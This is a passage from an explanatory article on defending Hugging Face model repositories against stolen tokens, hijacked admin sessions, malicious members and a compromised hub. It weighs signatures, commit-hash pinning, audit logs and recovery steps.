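A thief may not need Dana's key. The website uses her profile to determine which keys are hers, so someone who has taken over her login session could probably add a new key to it. The website would then mark the thief's commits as verified, although a user who had saved Dana's old public key could tell that they were signed with a different one.

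Keeping the private key on a separate hardware device prevents attackers from copying it, but malware on the laptop may be able to request signatures while the device is connected. With Sigstore, an attacker has to control the identity behind the signature. Someone who controls a publishing workflow can obtain valid signatures from it, just as they can obtain publishing tokens.

Recovering from a stolen key is also difficult. Dana can tell everyone to distrust the key, but this also casts doubt on the work she signed with it before the theft. Git commit dates don't prove which signatures came first, because whoever creates a commit can choose its date. A public log with its own timestamps can help if Dana knows roughly when the theft happened.

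### What a commit hash guarantees

Pinning to a commit hash protects a user from any commit that an attacker later adds to main. It requires no action by the maintainers and works whether the attacker has a token, a password or an admin's session.

A tag (a label such as "v1.0" that maintainers attach to a commit) gives a weaker guarantee than a hash, because someone with write access may be able to move it to a different commit.

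A commit hash covers large weight files only indirectly. Git hosts usually store such a file outside the commit and replace it with a small pointer that contains the file's hash, and the commit hash covers that pointer. These hashes protect against a compromised hub only if the user's software recomputes them after downloading. Otherwise, the user is trusting the hub to send the right files.

The hash also does not show that a maintainer accepted the version. Because Hugging Face keeps pull requests inside the original repository, a stranger's unmerged proposal has a commit hash there too. A misleading tutorial could presumably give readers that hash, and the files would download from the well-known repository's address. Users should check that the commit appears in the history of main.

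Pinning a model to a hash does not help if its files are deleted, so a team that depends on a model also needs its own copy. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026), a third-party collection, lists a change in which the developers of the transformers library skipped their tests of a model called Moshiko because its files were gone.

### How many users pin, and what it costs them

Jiang and colleagues could not measure pinning, because users choose the version on their own computers. Public code gives partial evidence. Siddiq and colleagues checked custom code on three hubs with Bandit, and its most common medium-severity warning was about unsafe downloads, usually those that don't fix a version. The warning appeared 3,803 times on Hugging Face, 983 times on OpenCSG and 466 times on ModelScope.

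These numbers don't show what share of downloads fail to fix a version, because Bandit does not count the downloads that do. They also describe code that model publishers wrote for their own repositories, not the programs of people who use the models. On Hugging Face, the 3,803 instances came from at most 2,824 of the 36,697 repositories with custom code, since Bandit found nothing in the rest. But if a repository's code never downloads anything, it doesn't show whether its author would have pinned a version.

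Some users who want to pin a model's version may fail to do so because they mistake trust_remote_code for a version setting. That setting allows whatever code main contains that day to run.

Custom code can also come from a different repository than the weights, and transformers has a separate option for setting the code's version. According to Releasebot, the library's release of 29 October 2026 passes this option to every loader function behind pipelines, its simplest interface. This suggests that some loaders had not been receiving it, so users who thought they had pinned the code may have been running the latest version.

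Pinning has a price, which an example makes clearer. Suppose an attacker's version stays on main for three days in a year, and the maintainers then remove it. A service that downloads the latest model every day will certainly receive it. A team that pins and moves to the newest version four times a year, on evenly spaced dates, has a chance of

4 × 3/365 ≈ 3.3%.

The same schedule also delays good changes. A fix that the maintainers publish on a random day takes about 46 days on average to reach the team. If the team accepts only versions that are at least a week old, it avoids the three-day attack altogether, but fixes then take about 53 days. Pinning also doesn't help for long against a hidden change to the weights that nobody discovers, because the team receives it at its next update.

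For most models, pinning probably has little downside, because maintainers rarely update them and there may be no later fix to miss. Some users do miss useful changes, though. For example, a user who pinned a version from before the maintainers added a Safetensors file still receives only the pickle file.

Old custom code can also stop working. In the forum posts that Siddiq and colleagues studied, developers complained that models failed after the library version changed. Teams that freeze the library too would miss fixes such as the diffusers security update of 27 October 2026, which closed another way around trust_remote_code. Pinning the model while updating the library keeps these fixes but requires some repair work.

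### What an organization can see in its logs

Anyone can read a public model's commit history. To review other actions, an organization needs the audit log, which is a paid feature. According to Hugging Face's *Audit Logs*, admins can see changes to membership, repository settings and billing. Each entry lists who acted, the type of action, a description, the date and time, a location and an anonymized IP address.

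The audit log and the commit history complement each other. If an attacker took over an admin's session and made an outside account a writer, the audit log should show the new role and the commit history should show whatever that account changed. If the attacker only used Dana's stolen token to push new weights, the audit log may show nothing, because Hugging Face does not list ordinary pushes among its main examples of logged events. The commit would carry Dana's name, and the organization might have no record of where the push came from.

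This also matters when a member says a thief made a harmful commit. An unexpected location in the audit log would support the claim, if the thief did something the log covers. An anonymized address may be enough to tell two countries apart, but perhaps not two computers in the same city.

Logs help only if somebody looks at them. *Hugging Face Audit Logs*, documentation from RunReveal, which sells log monitoring, explains that an outside program can automatically collect the entries, including sign-in events, and raise alerts. An intruder on the hub cannot reach an exported copy.

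Free organizations have no audit log, but Hugging Face offers webhooks, which send a message to another program when a repository changes. A volunteer project could use one to notify all its maintainers of every commit. If someone else pushed a commit in Dana's name, she would then find out within minutes.

### Reversing a change and warning users

Recovery has to start with removing the attacker's access. If Dana restores her model but leaves the stolen token, an added signing key or a trusted publisher in place, the attacker can change the model again. The organization then has to check every repository the account could change, which in Dana's case means all 20.

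For each altered model, maintainers need to know the last good version. The simplest way to restore it is to add a new commit with the old files. Everyone who requests the latest version then receives the good files, and the bad commit stays in the history as evidence. But anyone who pinned the bad commit still receives the altered files.

Maintainers can instead rewrite the history to leave out the bad commit. Each commit's hash depends on the one before it, so every later commit gets a new hash, and downloads pinned to the old hashes may fail. Jiang and colleagues warned that attackers could also rewrite a repository's history to hide malicious activity. Comparing the history with a list of known hashes kept outside the hub would reveal the change, because the old hashes would be missing.

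None of this works for files in Hugging Face's storage buckets, a newer service for data such as checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Hugging Face says files in these buckets can be changed and have no version history, so if an attacker overwrites one, there may be no earlier version to restore.

These measures do little to inform people who have already downloaded the bad version. Public download counts do not identify them, so maintainers cannot contact them unless the model is gated, in which case users share their contact details when they request access. For other models, maintainers can post a warning in the repository's documentation or pin a discussion to the top of the list. Only people who return to the page will see the warning, and a server that loads a saved copy will not receive it.

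An attacker with write access can also hide users' warnings before the real maintainers read them. According to Hugging Face, anyone with write access can lock a discussion, which stops new comments, and can permanently hide individual comments. Users who suspect a takeover should therefore contact the maintainers or Hugging Face outside the repository's discussions.

Software libraries have a better system for identifying bad versions. Their developers publish numbered security advisories, as Hugging Face did for the October flaw in diffusers, and automatic tools compare these with the versions a company has installed. Model commits usually have no advisories. Pinning is useful here even if it does not block an attack, because a company that records the hash of every model it runs can at least search its own list when it hears of a bad version.

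### Four controls against four attacks

The table compares the controls as Hugging Face offers them and includes the model-signing project under signatures. It assumes that the organization pays for an audit log and that the model was sound before the attack.

| Attack | Review | Signatures | Pinning | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen write token | Weak: the thief can push directly to main | Useful if users expect a signature, because the token does not contain the signing key | Strong for users who fixed an earlier version | Partial: the commit is visible, but under the owner's name |
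| Stolen administrator session | Weak: the thief can push directly and give other accounts write access | Partial: the thief could probably add a key to the profile, but not forge a signature from a key that users already know | Strong against altered files, useless against deletion | Useful: the audit log covers new members and changed settings |
| Malicious member | Weak now; a required second approval would make it strong | Weak: the member can sign with a valid key, though this makes the change harder to deny | Strong until the user moves to the altered version | Useful for identifying the account, but the member can blame a thief |
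| Compromised hub | None: an intruder can replace stored files without a pull request | Strong for signed files, if users check them with a key from elsewhere; the website's own mark proves nothing | Strong only if the user's software recomputes the hashes | Weak: the intruder may avoid or alter the records, though exported copies survive |
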